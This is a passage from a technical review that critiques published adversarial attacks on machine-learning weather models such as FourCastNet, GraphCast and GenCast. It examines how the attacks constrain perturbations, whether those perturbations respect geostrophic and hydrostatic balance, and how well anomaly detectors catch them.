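Vonich and Hakim used a smoothness penalty to keep noise out of their adjustments. Attackers also have reason to constrain a perturbation δ, because one that looks natural is harder to detect. Three published attacks restrict the shape of δ as well as its size. FABLE, by Deng and colleagues, steers the changes toward short wavelengths. WAAPO, by Arif and colleagues, confines them to one variable and one region and penalizes roughness. Cyc-Attack, the method in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, concentrates them around a tropical cyclone and smooths them. All three are designed mainly for stealth, whereas Ueyama and colleagues look for changes that the real atmosphere could undergo.

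| | FABLE | WAAPO | Cyc-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | CLCRN, and a FourCastNet retrained on one variable | FourCastNet | GraphCast |
| Grid | 1° (North America) and 5.625° (global) | 0.25° | 1° |
| Variables changed | The only one the model has | 2-metre temperature, out of 20 | 15 fields of wind, pressure, temperature and geopotential |
| Constraint on shape | Penalty on changes in seven wavelet bands, lighter for finer ones | Regional mask; penalty on the roughness of whole fields | Largest changes near the storm tracks; smoothed gradients |
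| Limit on each change | 2.5 standard deviations | None | 3 standard deviations |
| Plausibility test | Autocorrelation of the altered input | None beyond the penalties | Range of the altered values |

None of these constraints links one variable to another, so all three attacks can violate geostrophic and hydrostatic balance in any model that includes the relevant variables.

### FABLE's eight wavelet bands

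Deng and colleagues split the input with a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces two neighbouring values a and b with (a + b)/√2, proportional to their average, and (a − b)/√2, proportional to their difference. FABLE applies the transform along time, longitude and latitude, so each block of eight values (a 2 × 2 square of grid points at two successive times) becomes eight coefficients. One is proportional to the block's average. The other seven measure contrasts within the block: three along one dimension, three along two dimensions at once, and one along all three, which is a spatial checkerboard that changes sign from one time to the next. A band is the set of coefficients of one kind from all the blocks.

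The attack changes these coefficients to minimize

(misfit to the false forecast) + λ Σ ω_b ‖change in band b‖,

with λ = 10⁻⁶. The weight ω_b is 0.8 for contrasts along one direction, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for three, so the finest changes cost least.

It is unclear how FABLE treats the band of block averages. Deng and colleagues leave it out of the penalty because even small changes to it alter the whole signal, but this alone would let the attack change the averages without penalty. Their algorithm updates all eight bands, whereas their discussion of running time mentions excluding perturbations to the averages. If the averages can change without penalty, FABLE favours broad changes over fine ones, the opposite of its stated purpose. If they are held fixed, δ must sum to zero within every block. The released code should show which version produced the results.

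δ can be broad in space even when the block averages are fixed. For example, if it warms the whole continent at one time step and cools it by the same amount at the next, the two changes cancel within every block. In FABLE's terms, this is a contrast along time only, and the penalty allows it at a weight of 0.8.

Which wavelengths count as short also depends on the grid. On the 5.625° grid, the shortest wave spans 11.25°, or about 1,250 km at the equator, which is the size of an ordinary weather system. A 1° grid can represent waves as short as 222 km. These experiments therefore don't show how models respond to noise near the scale of GraphCast's grid.

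### Why preserving autocorrelation favours short waves

Deng and colleagues argue that FABLE preserves the autocorrelation of weather fields because it puts its changes into the finest bands. On this account, the perturbation δ can preserve a field's smoothness without being smooth itself, because of how it combines with the field.

Let δ have s times the standard deviation of the original field. Write ρ_l for the correlation of the field with itself at a lag of l steps, r_l for the same correlation in δ, and c_l for the correlation between the field and δ at that lag (averaged over both directions). The autocorrelation of the altered field is then

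(ρ_l + 2s c_l + s² r_l) / (1 + 2s c_0 + s²).

For small s, this differs from ρ_l by about 2s(c_l − c_0 ρ_l). If δ is uncorrelated with the field, that term vanishes and the difference is about s²(r_l − ρ_l).

A fine δ, which changes sign from point to point, is almost uncorrelated with a smooth field, because its positive and negative parts fall on nearly equal values and cancel. A smooth δ is usually somewhat correlated with the weather, especially in a series of only 12 time steps. If s is 0.01, a fine δ changes the autocorrelation by at most 0.0002, whereas a smooth δ for which c_l − c_0 ρ_l is 0.1 changes it by 0.002. The measure therefore favours a δ that is as weakly correlated with the weather as possible.

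Among perturbations uncorrelated with the field, one whose autocorrelation matches that of the weather scores best on this measure, since r_l − ρ_l is then zero. But the factor s² makes this advantage negligible. Computing the autocorrelation of δ alone would avoid the problem.

Deng and colleagues measure spatial autocorrelation with Moran's I, which multiplies the departures from the mean at two locations, takes a weighted average of this product over all pairs of locations, and divides by the variance. They weight each pair by one over the distance between its locations. Distant pairs each count for less, but there are so many more of them that immediate neighbours carry only about 6% of the total weight on an evenly spaced global grid with 625 km between points. Moran's I with these weights therefore mostly reflects broad contrasts, such as that between the tropics and the poles, and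 is a poor detector of grid-scale noise.

Two theorems support the approach. The first is about a one-dimensional signal whose fine coefficients are smaller in total than its coarse ones, as they are in weather data. It states that if an attacker may change either kind by up to the same amount, the largest possible change in autocorrelation is smaller for the fine ones. The proof derives an upper bound for each case and compares them, but a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller maximum unless the signal can reach both bounds, which the proof does not show.

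The theorem also uses a different quantity from the experiments. It adds up products of values without dividing by the variance of the altered signal. Multiplying a whole field by 1.1 raises these sums by 21%, so this smooth change counts as a large disturbance under the theorem, even though it leaves the autocorrelation measured in the experiments unchanged.

The second theorem states that if the fine coefficients change less than the coarse ones, the altered signal stays closer to the original. This condition is nearly the same as the conclusion. A Haar transform preserves the sum of squares, so a change of a given size moves the signal by the same distance whichever band it is in.

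### FABLE's scores and the size of δ

The global experiments use the retrained FourCastNet, which predicts the next three days of one variable from its previous three days. The goal is to raise or lower the 2-metre temperature forecast by 9 to 10 K at a random location, with smaller changes around it. The table compares FABLE with five alternatives. ALA uses the Adam optimizer directly on the grid values. TAAOWPF takes many steps of equal size for every value, STPGD does the same at selected locations, and FGSM takes a single step. The noise attack uses the best of several random perturbations.

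| Attack | Error at the target (lower is better) | Average change to the input (K) | Change in Moran's I | Change in temporal autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 3.05 | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.029 |
| ALA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.0019 | 0.074 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.0019 | 0.079 |
| STPGD | 6.09 | 0.48 | 0.0023 | 0.060 |
| FGSM | 21.3 | 2.1 | 0.0083 | 0.175 |
| Noise | 37.6 | 3.6 | 0.0435 | 0.225 |

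(The third column multiplies the reported average change in normalized units by the standard deviation of the temperature data, 21.05 K.)

FABLE has the best realism scores in this table, but its δ is also the smallest, and smaller changes are harder to notice. Its average change is 42% of ALA's and its effect on temporal autocorrelation is 39% of ALA's, so the smaller size could account for nearly all of that improvement. Relative to its size, FABLE disturbs Moran's I about twice as much as ALA does. It also misses the target by almost five times as much.

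The temperature experiment over North America is a better comparison because the two attacks there are almost equal in size (0.0140 and 0.0149 standard deviations on average) and reach the target about equally well. FABLE changes the temporal autocorrelation 18% less than ALA but changes Moran's I 35% more. FABLE has the best temporal score on three of the four datasets and the best spatial score on one. For rainfall over North America, FGSM, the crudest of the optimized attacks, has the best spatial score.

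Results from varying the strength of the penalty support the same conclusion. When Deng and colleagues raised λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the average change fell 22-fold and the change in Moran's I fell 49-fold, while the error at the target rose by less than half. They explain that a stronger penalty suppresses fine-scale changes and so gives smoother patterns, but this is hard to reconcile with their argument that fine-scale changes preserve the autocorrelation. A simpler explanation is that a smaller δ disturbs everything less, including the autocorrelation.

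One of the four datasets shows that a perturbation can score well on realism and still be physically impossible. Besides temperature, Deng and colleagues attack forecasts of incident solar radiation. The largest six-hour total in their data is 27.9 million joules per square metre, an average of 1,290 W/m². This matches the maximum sunlight at the top of the atmosphere over six hours and is more than reaches the ground, so the variable is almost certainly the sunlight above the atmosphere. The date, time and location determine that quantity, and observation error doesn't affect it, so every nonzero δ is physically impossible. Yet FABLE's change in Moran's I is only 0.0003 here, the lowest of its four scores.

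Deng and colleagues also tested whether three anomaly detectors could recognize the altered temperature inputs. A detector based on principal components caught 7% of FABLE's inputs and 9% of ALA's, while Local Outlier Factor caught 53% and 58%. Isolation Forest caught 95% and 97%, but its precision was only about 65%, so for every 100 altered inputs in the test it also flagged about 50 clean ones. If the two sets were equally large, it flagged about half of the clean inputs. FABLE was slightly harder to detect than ALA in each case, as one would expect from its smaller δ.

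FABLE cannot be tested for balance between variables because each of these models has only one. Deng and colleagues leave attacks on several variables to future work and name physical consistency between the variables as a key challenge.

### WAAPO's changes to the 2-metre temperature

FourCastNet has the variables that balance requires, but WAAPO leaves most of them unchanged. One experiment changes the 2-metre temperature over the whole globe, and another changes it only within a rectangle of 200 × 300 grid points (50° of longitude by 75° of latitude) around South America. The attack tries to make the one-day forecast match the state forecast for five days ahead. There is no explicit limit on the size of δ.

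Arif and colleagues report that size only relative to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in all 20 variables. For the global attack, the ratio of 0.565 amounts to about 0.76 standard deviations per altered value. The regional ratio is only 0.105, but that attack changes just 60,000 values, compared with 721 × 1,440 × 20 ≈ 20.8 million for the noise. Its root-mean-square change per altered value is therefore

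0.105 × 0.3 × √(20.8 million / 60,000) ≈ 0.59

standard deviations. With the 21 K standard deviation from the data of Deng and colleagues, the changes are about 16 K for the global attack and 12 K for the regional one. Arif and colleagues do not give these temperatures. The conversion assumes that FourCastNet's normalization uses a similar standard deviation, and that the regional attack fills its rectangle and changes nothing but the temperature. If it changed all 20 variables, the regional figure would drop to about 3 K.

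Either way, these perturbations are far larger than ordinary analysis errors, which reach about 1 K. The normalized units make this hard to see because most of the 21 K comes from the contrast between tropics and poles. At a given place in the Amazon, the temperature at a fixed hour rarely changes by more than a few kelvin from day to day.

The global δ is probably also much larger than the change it produces, since the temperature at most places shifts by much less than 16 K in five days. Much of δ may therefore have no effect on the forecast. Arif and colleagues run Adam for 1,000 steps without limiting the size of δ, so changes that don't affect FourCastNet's forecast can build up.

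The smoothness penalty does little to prevent this. It applies only when the total variation of a whole field, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring grid points, exceeds a threshold. For the 2-metre temperature the threshold is 27,920. If that is in normalized units, it corresponds to an average difference of about 0.3 K between neighbours, which is reasonable for real weather. If δ warmed the whole South American rectangle evenly by 12 K (0.59 in normalized units) and changed nothing outside it, the temperature would jump only at the rectangle's edge. The edge is 1,000 grid points long, so the jump would add at most 1,000 × 0.59 = 590 to the total variation, or 2% of the threshold.

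The penalty can also fail to suppress fine noise if the noise is faint. An alternating pattern of 0.05 K raises some differences between neighbours by 0.1 K and lowers others by the same amount. Wherever neighbouring temperatures already differ by more than 0.1 K, these increases and decreases cancel in the sum. Strong noise does not cancel, so total variation is a reasonable defence against large speckles. Arif and colleagues show that the penalty makes the edges of the patch less visible.

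A second penalty is meant to keep values within a realistic range, with the largest value in a five-day forecast as the limit. But all but one of the published limits are below 0.00001, while the largest value in a normalized field is usually several standard deviations. If the attack used these limits, every field always exceeds them, and the penalty does not separate realistic values from unrealistic ones.

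The balance tests cannot detect a change to the 2-metre temperature alone, but it still has physical consequences, which depend on how deep the warm air is. If a warming of 12 K at the ground fades to zero at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the air in between warms by 6 K on average and the layer thickens by nearly 30 metres. If the height of the 850 hPa level is fixed, the surface pressure then has to fall by about 3 hPa, but WAAPO leaves it unchanged.

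Warming only a thin layer at the ground would hardly change the pressure, but it would make the air unstable. The temperature can fall by about 15 K over 1.5 km before air near the ground starts to rise by itself. The usual difference is around 10 K, and the attack would raise it to 22 K. Convection would mix the extra heat upward within hours. A cooling of 12 K near the ground is less far-fetched, since it resembles the shallow layer of cold air that forms on a clear, calm night, but such a layer would not cover a whole continent and the adjoining oceans at once.

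A temperature change of this size would also be easy to check. Mahendran and colleagues suggest comparing incoming data with earlier states and with neighbouring weather stations. South America has many stations that measure the temperature at 2 metres directly, and their readings would all differ from the altered field. Real tampering is likely to be far more local. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* mentions a French investigation into suspected interference with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Comparing data with neighbouring stations is well suited to such a case.

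The regional attack changed the forecast over South America, but the result did not resemble the target there. Arif and colleagues suspect this is because FourCastNet mixes information across the globe, which dilutes a local change. Deng and colleagues object to regional masks because the sudden edge can itself disturb the spatial autocorrelation.

### Cyc-Attack's changes to cyclone tracks

Cyc-Attack is the only one of the three that changes several related variables together. It targets cyclone tracks, which a separate program, TempestExtremes, extracts from the forecast. TempestExtremes identifies cyclones by low sea-level pressure beneath a warm core, then links them into tracks using conditions on wind speed and duration. An attacker cannot compute gradients through these fixed rules, so Cyc-Attack trains a neural network to imitate the program and uses that network's gradients.

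The attack first alters the forecast itself until it contains the desired track. It then searches for changes to GraphCast's two input states that lead to a similar forecast, and finally refines these changes using the track alone. Grid points on the original and desired tracks receive the full change at each step, and points farther away receive progressively less. A penalty further limits distant changes. The method also smooths each gradient by an amount that depends on the variable.

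In 9.5-day forecasts of ten major cyclones, the method produced about 65% of the desired tracks. ALA produced 4%, even though its changes to the input were nearly nine times as large on average. Keeping δ smooth and close to the storm therefore did not make the attack less effective, at least compared with this one alternative.

Part of δ must be unbalanced, because the attack changes the wind at 300, 500, 700 and 850 hPa but the geopotential only at 300 and 500 hPa. At 700 and 850 hPa, the added wind has no matching change in height, so the whole wind perturbation is geostrophic residual. The same holds for gradient wind balance, which suits a cyclone better. In the vertical, the attack moves the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces but leaves the height and temperature at 400 hPa fixed.

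The attack might still work in the real atmosphere despite this imbalance, because most of a rotating wind survives geostrophic adjustment at the scale of a storm. Separating the wind changes into rotating and converging or diverging parts would show how much of the change could last.

In maps of the changes for Hurricane Irene (2011), the wind changes are strong and local, while the changes to pressure and geopotential are weaker and smoother. The paper attributes the strong wind changes to the need to create hurricane conditions where there were none. Balance would produce a similar contrast, because balanced wind has relatively more variance at short wavelengths than height does. But the attack smooths each variable's gradient by a different amount, which alone could produce this contrast. Running the attack with equal smoothing for all variables would distinguish between the explanations.

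The paper's plausibility test compares the range of altered values with the range in data for 285 cyclones. Wind and sea-level pressure stay within it:

| Variable | Largest value in the data | Largest altered value |
|---|---|---|
| Eastward or westward wind at 10 m | 36.4 m/s | 31.5 m/s |
| Northward or southward wind at 10 m | 36.7 m/s | 27.0 m/s |
| Sea-level pressure | 1,068 hPa | 1,051 hPa |
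| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 6,025 m | 6,457 m |
| Height of the 300 hPa surface | 9,866 m | 10,640 m |

(The paper gives geopotential, which the table converts to height.)

The geopotential values, which the paper describes as slightly outside the range, exceed it by a very large amount in physical terms. Raising the 500 hPa surface by another 431 metres requires the air between 1,000 and 500 hPa to be about 21 K warmer than in the most extreme case in the data, or the sea-level pressure to be about 50 hPa higher. Higher pressure can't explain the excess, because the highest altered sea-level pressure is below the highest in the data. With ordinary pressure at the ground, the lower half of the atmosphere would have to average about 40 °C.

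The limit of three standard deviations allows such values. The global standard deviation of the 500 hPa height is about 300 metres, so the limit permits changes of up to about 900 metres. The paper suggests a tighter limit, which would probably bring the values back into range. They could still be implausible for their location, because the test does not account for where a value occurs. For example, a 500 hPa height of 5,900 metres is within the range and ordinary in the subtropics, but far too high for the Arctic in winter.

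A detector based on principal components gives some indirect evidence about the shape of the perturbations. It learns the main patterns in clean inputs, which account for 95% of the variance of each variable, and measures how much of a new input these patterns fail to reproduce. Clean inputs scored 0.825 on average, Cyc-Attack's inputs 1.12 and ALA's 165. ALA's excess over the clean score is about 550 times Cyc-Attack's. ALA's changes were nearly nine times as large, but because the score depends on squared errors, this difference in size explains a factor of only about 75. The remaining difference suggests that ALA's δ also has a less natural shape. The part that the patterns fail to reproduce could be fine noise, or broad patterns that do not occur in a few hundred samples of weather.

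At a threshold that 5% of clean inputs exceed, the detector flagged three of Cyc-Attack's ten inputs and all ten of ALA's. After learning from other Cyc-Attack examples which variables to weight more heavily, it caught eight of Cyc-Attack's ten without flagging any clean input. At the strictest threshold it still caught none of the ten. The altered inputs evidently have recurring features in particular variables, even though the smoothing hides them from a detector that weights all variables equally.

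The attack could not produce some of the target tracks. For Hurricane Zeta (2020), it could remove the storm from the forecast or shift the track by an average of 180 or 240 km. With a target 480 km away, the storm followed the desired track for a few steps and then left it. With a target 755 km away, the original storm disappeared but no new one formed along the desired track. Altering the forecast directly can produce tracks that altering the input cannot, because GraphCast does not have to generate them. The paper suggests that no permitted change to the two input states may lead to the most distant tracks, although the failure of one optimizer does not prove this.

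GraphCast's learned behaviour thus limits which false forecasts an attacker can obtain, and this probably makes them look more like real weather. It does not limit the input in a comparable way, and the same attack raised the input's 500 hPa surface by hundreds of metres more than any storm in the data.

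## Perturbations constrained by atmospheric dynamics or by a learned distribution

Limits on size, smoothness and location don't constrain how wind, temperature and pressure change together. An attacker who wants a perturbation δ that could occur in the real atmosphere has to add such a constraint, for instance by penalizing imbalance or by searching only among balanced perturbations. A looser option is to keep the altered state close to states that are likely under a generative model.

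No published attack on a global learned model appears to impose geostrophic or hydrostatic balance explicitly, though Ueyama and colleagues use a generative model to keep their perturbations realistic. Estimates of a balance constraint's likely effect therefore have to come from theory and from data assimilation, where such constraints are routine.

### Penalizing the balance residual

With a penalty, the attacker minimizes

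J( f_T(X + δ) ) + μ_g ‖r_g‖² + μ_h ‖r_h‖²  subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where r_g and r_h are the geostrophic and hydrostatic residuals of δ, and μ_g and μ_h set the strength of the penalties. The residuals have to be those of δ alone. If the penalty acted on X + δ, the optimizer could lower it by cancelling the natural ageostrophic wind in X, and that takes an unbalanced δ.

A penalty reduces imbalance but doesn't quite remove it, and the remaining imbalance can matter a lot. An example is the invented network described earlier, which computes 3T − 2z from a layer's normalized temperature T and thickness z, and overreacts when the two move apart. The table gives the most effective δ of size ε for penalties that shrink its unbalanced part by different factors.

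| Shrinkage of the unbalanced part | Unbalanced share of the variance of δ | Change in the output | Share of that change due to imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 3.6ε | 96% |
| Tenfold | 20% | 2.2ε | 71% |
| Hundredfold | 0.25% | 0.9ε | 20% |
| Exact balance | 0% | 0.7ε | 0% |

In the second row, δ is 80% balanced, but the unbalanced part produces 80% of its effect. Requiring exact balance removes that 80%, all of which comes from a model response that was never checked during training. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the effect is physical.

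The optimizer will also exploit any changes the balance tests miss, such as changes to humidity. Penalties also compete with the target. Subramaniam and colleagues added a hydrostatic penalty when training their forecast model, but the penalty fell only in the lowest two layers. They attribute this to the coarse vertical levels and the competing forecast-error terms.

Too strong a penalty would also exclude real rain-bearing disturbances. *B-review list of references*, an annotated bibliography on background errors, notes a similar risk in assimilation, where geostrophically balanced corrections may increase the error if the flow is ageostrophic. Penalizing only the part of the residual that exceeds the residual found in differences between ERA5 ensemble members would make more sense.

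### Searching among balanced perturbations

Weather services meet the same problem whenever they make an analysis. If a balloon finds the 500 hPa surface higher than forecast, the wind and temperature around it should change as well. According to *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting*, the correlations in the background-error covariance matrix B bring this about. B is too large to store, so services define it through a change of variables,

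δ = Uχ.

Here χ is a list of control variables, chosen so that their errors are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, and U turns them into wind, temperature and height. For the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa, where balance requires about 20.3 m of thickness per kelvin, a two-variable version is

δT = σ₁χ₁,  δ(thickness) = 20.3 δT + σ₂χ₂,

with temperature in kelvin and thickness in metres. χ₁ carries the balanced part and χ₂ the departure from balance. Let σ₁ be 1 K and σ₂ be 5 m. Warming the layer by 1 K with the matching thickness then has size 1. Warming it without changing the thickness requires χ₂ = −4.1, which makes the size 4.2. An attacker who limits the size of χ pays heavily for imbalance, and one who fixes χ₂ at zero gets exact balance. The computation needs only one extra step, because the gradient with respect to χ is Uᵀg.

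How much a balance constraint weakens an attack depends on the gradient. Geostrophic and hydrostatic balance leave about a quarter of the dimensions free in height, temperature and wind. If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions, its balanced part would be half as long as the full gradient, so the attack would lose half of its first-order effect. It would lose more if the network is oversensitive to unnatural combinations of these variables.

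The guarantee is only as good as U itself. *A unified neural background-error covariance model* (Melinc, Perkan and Zaplotnik, 2025) explains that operational systems treat the rotating part of the wind error as nearly balanced and the converging or diverging part as nearly unbalanced. This suits the midlatitudes, but the systems still don't represent tropical balances. The approach also works less well at very long wavelengths, where the wind adjusts to the height field instead of the reverse.

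A simpler construction draws a random stream function ψ at each level and sets the wind to u = −∂ψ/∂y and v = ∂ψ/∂x, so that it neither converges nor diverges. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes such perturbations in a study of four learned models, including GraphCast and Aurora. The perturbations are not in geostrophic balance because they change only the wind, but at the scale of weather systems most of a rotational wind persists as the atmosphere adjusts toward balance. An attacker could optimize ψ instead of drawing it at random.

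A neural network can also learn which values go together. Melinc and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce 20 fields on a 1° grid (1.3 million values) to 12,100 numbers. They assimilated a single reading by adjusting the compressed numbers. A reading of 500 hPa height 30 m above the forecast over Ljubljana produced a clockwise wind around the high and warmer air below it. The change in eastward wind between 700 and 500 hPa closely matched thermal wind balance. Over the equatorial Atlantic, a reading of extra water vapour produced converging wind near the surface and diverging wind at 200 hPa, as tropical rain does. Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning*, also found that corrections spread sensibly to unobserved variables, even when they treated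 the errors of the compressed numbers as independent.

An attack could search the same compressed space. If D is the decoder, z the compressed state and ζ a small change to it, then

δ = D(z + ζ) − D(z).

Both terms must be decoded states, because compression error can exceed the perturbation. *Appa* (2025), whose autoencoder compresses 450-fold, reports errors below 0.1 standard deviations (about 30 m for 500 hPa height) for only about half of the reconstructed variables. Compression would also remove fine noise, since the autoencoder of Melinc and colleagues loses much of the small-scale variance in wind and humidity. But their tests examined the effect of assimilating a single observation, whereas an attacker's optimizer would search for the ζ that the decoder handles worst. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack on a forecast model.

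### What a generative model can and cannot vouch for

At each refinement step, a diffusion model such as GenCast in effect estimates the direction in which the probability density p(X) of atmospheric states rises fastest. Guidance adds a second pull, toward states with a chosen property:

∇ log p(X | target) = ∇ log p(X) + ∇ log p(target | X).

If the pull toward likely weather and the pull toward the target were both exact and correctly weighted, guidance would sample states in proportion to their true probability given the target. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses guidance to make cBottle generate tropical cyclones at chosen places. The guidance strength is set largely by experiment, as it usually is. If it is too strong, the pull toward the target overrides the pull toward likely weather.

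Manshausen and colleagues also calculate how much more probable guidance made each generated state, by comparing its density with and without guidance. The same ratio would measure the plausibility of an attack's altered state, but only according to the model. They cite a finding that generative models can assign higher density to a different kind of data than to data like their training set.

A field can also have a high probability density without being typical. For a million independent, normally distributed values, the field of zeros has a probability density e^500,000 times that of a typical draw, though it contains no weather. An attacker who maximized density alone would tend to weaken the weather patterns in the field.

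### Steering GenCast away from heavy rain

Ueyama and colleagues study weather control by looking for a small change to the atmosphere that would reduce the rain in a forecast flood. A real intervention takes time to prepare, so they alter GenCast's 12-hour forecast instead of the analysis. They try to reduce the rain that falls in the following 12 hours, which gives the change only one GenCast step to take effect.

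GenCast refines noise into the change over the next 12 hours in 20 steps. At each step except the last, the method moves the network's current estimate Ẑ of that change, in normalized units:

Z̃ = Ẑ − λ∇L,

where L is the average rain over the target region in the following 12 hours and λ is the strength of the guidance. The remaining refinement steps can then correct whatever is unnatural about the move. δ is the difference between the guided and unguided states. Unlike the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, the method sets no explicit limit on the size of δ.

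Ueyama and colleagues drew their test events from 2022 data on a 1° grid. They took all land points where 12-hour rain exceeded its normal value by about 67 mm, merged duplicates and kept the cases that GenCast had forecast, which left 219 events. Each target region extends 2° in every direction from the event. They also ran the earlier attack on the same forecast states for comparison. The table converts their rainfall errors to millimetres.

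| Method | Rain removed in GenCast | Root-mean-square change outside the target (mm) | Mean absolute change outside the target (mm) | Rain removed in GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 95% | 1.60 | 0.435 | 48% |
| Guidance, λ = 1,000 | 31% | 0.09 | 0.003 | 15% |
| Guidance, λ = 2,500 | 54% | 0.18 | 0.005 | 30% |
| Guidance, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 0.26 | 0.008 | 43% |
| Guidance, λ = 7,500 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.008 | 51% |
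| Guidance, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 0.34 | 0.010 | 56% |

The attack and the two strongest guidance settings brought every target point below the 67 mm threshold. The weakest setting did so for 78% of them.

Outside the target, the attack changes the forecast far more than guidance does. If the change were equally large wherever it occurred, the two error measures would imply that the attack altered about 7% of the world's grid points and the strongest guidance altered 0.1%, or about 60 points. On a score that compares where heavy rain falls before and after the intervention, where 1 is a perfect match, the attack gets 0.47 to 0.58 and guidance gets at least 0.96.

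In GraphCast, however, the attack's changes outside the target shrink to 0.19 mm (root mean square) and 0.029 mm (mean absolute), almost the same as for strong guidance. The worldwide disturbance is thus specific to GenCast. GenCast may be too sensitive to δ, but the comparison is fair only if the attacked and standard forecasts used the same random noise. Comparing two unaltered forecasts with different noise would show how much the noise matters.

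Guidance also moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, while the attack made it vanish, most clearly in cases from India and Mozambique. Ueyama and colleagues call the vanishing rain unrealistic. It is suspicious, but water that does not fall can stay in the air as vapour. A rainfall of 67 mm is roughly all the vapour in a humid tropical column, so such rain depends on a steady inflow of moisture. A δ that weakened this inflow could reduce rain without immediately increasing it nearby. A water budget for the region would settle whether the loss is realistic.

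The experiments with both methods also perturb only temperature and the two horizontal wind components. (Ueyama and colleagues leave out humidity because nobody could dry the air over an open ocean fast enough.) The altered state therefore combines the temperature and wind of one likely state with the heights and humidity of another, and GenCast's sampling does not ensure that the combination is likely. Any layer that δ warms fails the hydrostatic test because its thickness stays the same. A physics-based model that calculates heights from temperature would supply the missing change in heights. For such a model, the better test is thermal wind balance between the temperature and wind in δ, which nobody has reported.

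### The vertical profile

Ueyama and colleagues test plausibility in three ways. They first measure the size of δ at each pressure level. The attack's perturbations are largest at upper levels, for both temperature and wind. With guidance, the temperature changes concentrate at low levels and the wind changes at middle levels, closer to where heavy rain forms.

Upper-level changes can matter physically, as Ueyama and colleagues partly concede. Warming the air between 400 and 200 hPa by 1 K reduces the energy available to a thunderstorm's rising air by about 287 × ln 2 ≈ 200 joules per kilogram, compared with the one or two thousand available in strong storms. Diverging wind near the top of a storm also helps sustain it. Changes at 50 hPa, in the stratosphere, would be much harder to defend, so the test should separate the levels above the tropopause from those just below it.

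The profiles may also reflect units more than physics. Guidance adjusts the normalized 12-hour change. If S converts that change to physical units, one guidance step changes the state by −λS²g, where g is the gradient with respect to the state. This gives more weight to variables and levels that usually change a lot in 12 hours. The attack instead limits the standard deviation of each variable. Running the attack with the S² weighting would show how much of the difference comes from the sampling.

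Ueyama and colleagues add that guided perturbations are smooth because they come from gradients, and so lack the sharp contrasts that would excite spurious gravity waves. But the attack also uses gradients, and even a perfectly smooth perturbation generates gravity waves if it is unbalanced.

### Drift in the internal representation

The second test compared the output of GenCast's main processing stage at each refinement step with the output for reanalysis inputs. The attacked forecast came closer to the reanalysis until about step 13 or 14 and then moved sharply away, inside and outside the target region. The guided forecasts stayed closer throughout, and outside the target they were indistinguishable from the standard forecast.

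This test is nearly circular, because guidance keeps δ near states to which GenCast assigns high probability, and the test also uses GenCast to evaluate the result. The reference is also a state that leads to heavy rain, so a successful intervention should move away from it. The attack removes more rain than guidance does at any setting, so it would be fairer to compare the methods at equal rain reduction. The strongest guidance, at 85%, comes close enough to the attack's reduction to suggest that the attack does drift more.

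An internal distance does not necessarily measure anything physical either. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, split GraphCast's internal state into features and switched them off one at a time. One feature stays tied to fixed points of the mesh whatever the weather, and it corresponds to no recognizable atmospheric quantity. Yet switching it off raised the two-day error in the 500 hPa height by 1.50 m, or 19%. GenCast also works on a mesh, so its internal distances could depend on features like this.

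More specific internal tests are possible. When Gu and Last reset a feature associated with convection to its storm-free level, the forecast deepening of seven tropical cyclones fell by a median of 2.5 hPa, compared with less than 0.1 hPa for unrelated features that were equally active. A physical explanation would be more credible if a rain-reducing δ worked mainly through such a feature, though the feature's convection label rests on statistical association. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) translates the inner layers of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into weather fields and computes their ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind. All three models closely match ERA5 once ERA5 is made equally smooth. Decoding an attacked GenCast forecast in the same way would describe the drift in terms of geostrophic balance.

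### The effect in GraphCast

The third test feeds GenCast's perturbations to GraphCast. The attack keeps 50% of its rain reduction in GraphCast, and guidance keeps 48% to 66%, with more kept at stronger settings. Up to λ = 5,000, the attack still removes more rain in GraphCast than guidance does. This suggests that the attack doesn't work only through peculiarities of GenCast.

The better argument for guidance is that its perturbations are smaller than the attack's at every setting, yet remove more rain in GraphCast at λ = 7,500 and above. They evidently transfer better for their size.

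Agreement between these two models is weak evidence of a physical effect, however, because they share a developer, a mesh-based design and training data. As described, the test also gives GraphCast two states 12 hours apart, although the model was trained on states six hours apart, so GraphCast is outside its normal conditions even before δ is added.

### Runs in a physics-based model

Ueyama and colleagues give several reasons for not running their perturbations in a physics-based model. Such models prepare their input differently, need careful configuration and tuning, and require balanced, physically consistent initial conditions. A generated δ is not guaranteed to grow, and an unbalanced one may decay quickly. The practical reasons are fair, but rapid decay would itself be a result, because it would mean that the intervention does not work outside learned models.

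Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, show that the test is feasible. They used FuXi to compute the perturbation that most changes the forecast around a typhoon five days ahead, for 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023 that were not in FuXi's training data. They then added each perturbation to the initial state of WRF, a regional physics-based model, on a 15 km grid.

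The constraints on δ are loose and don't enforce balance. δ may change the temperature and wind above the 925 hPa level anywhere over the western North Pacific and East Asia. Its average energy must stay below 0.4 m²/s², equivalent to a wind of about 0.9 m/s everywhere, which is close to the size of analysis errors. Each of the 200 steps removes scales below 2°, or about 200 km, from the gradient.

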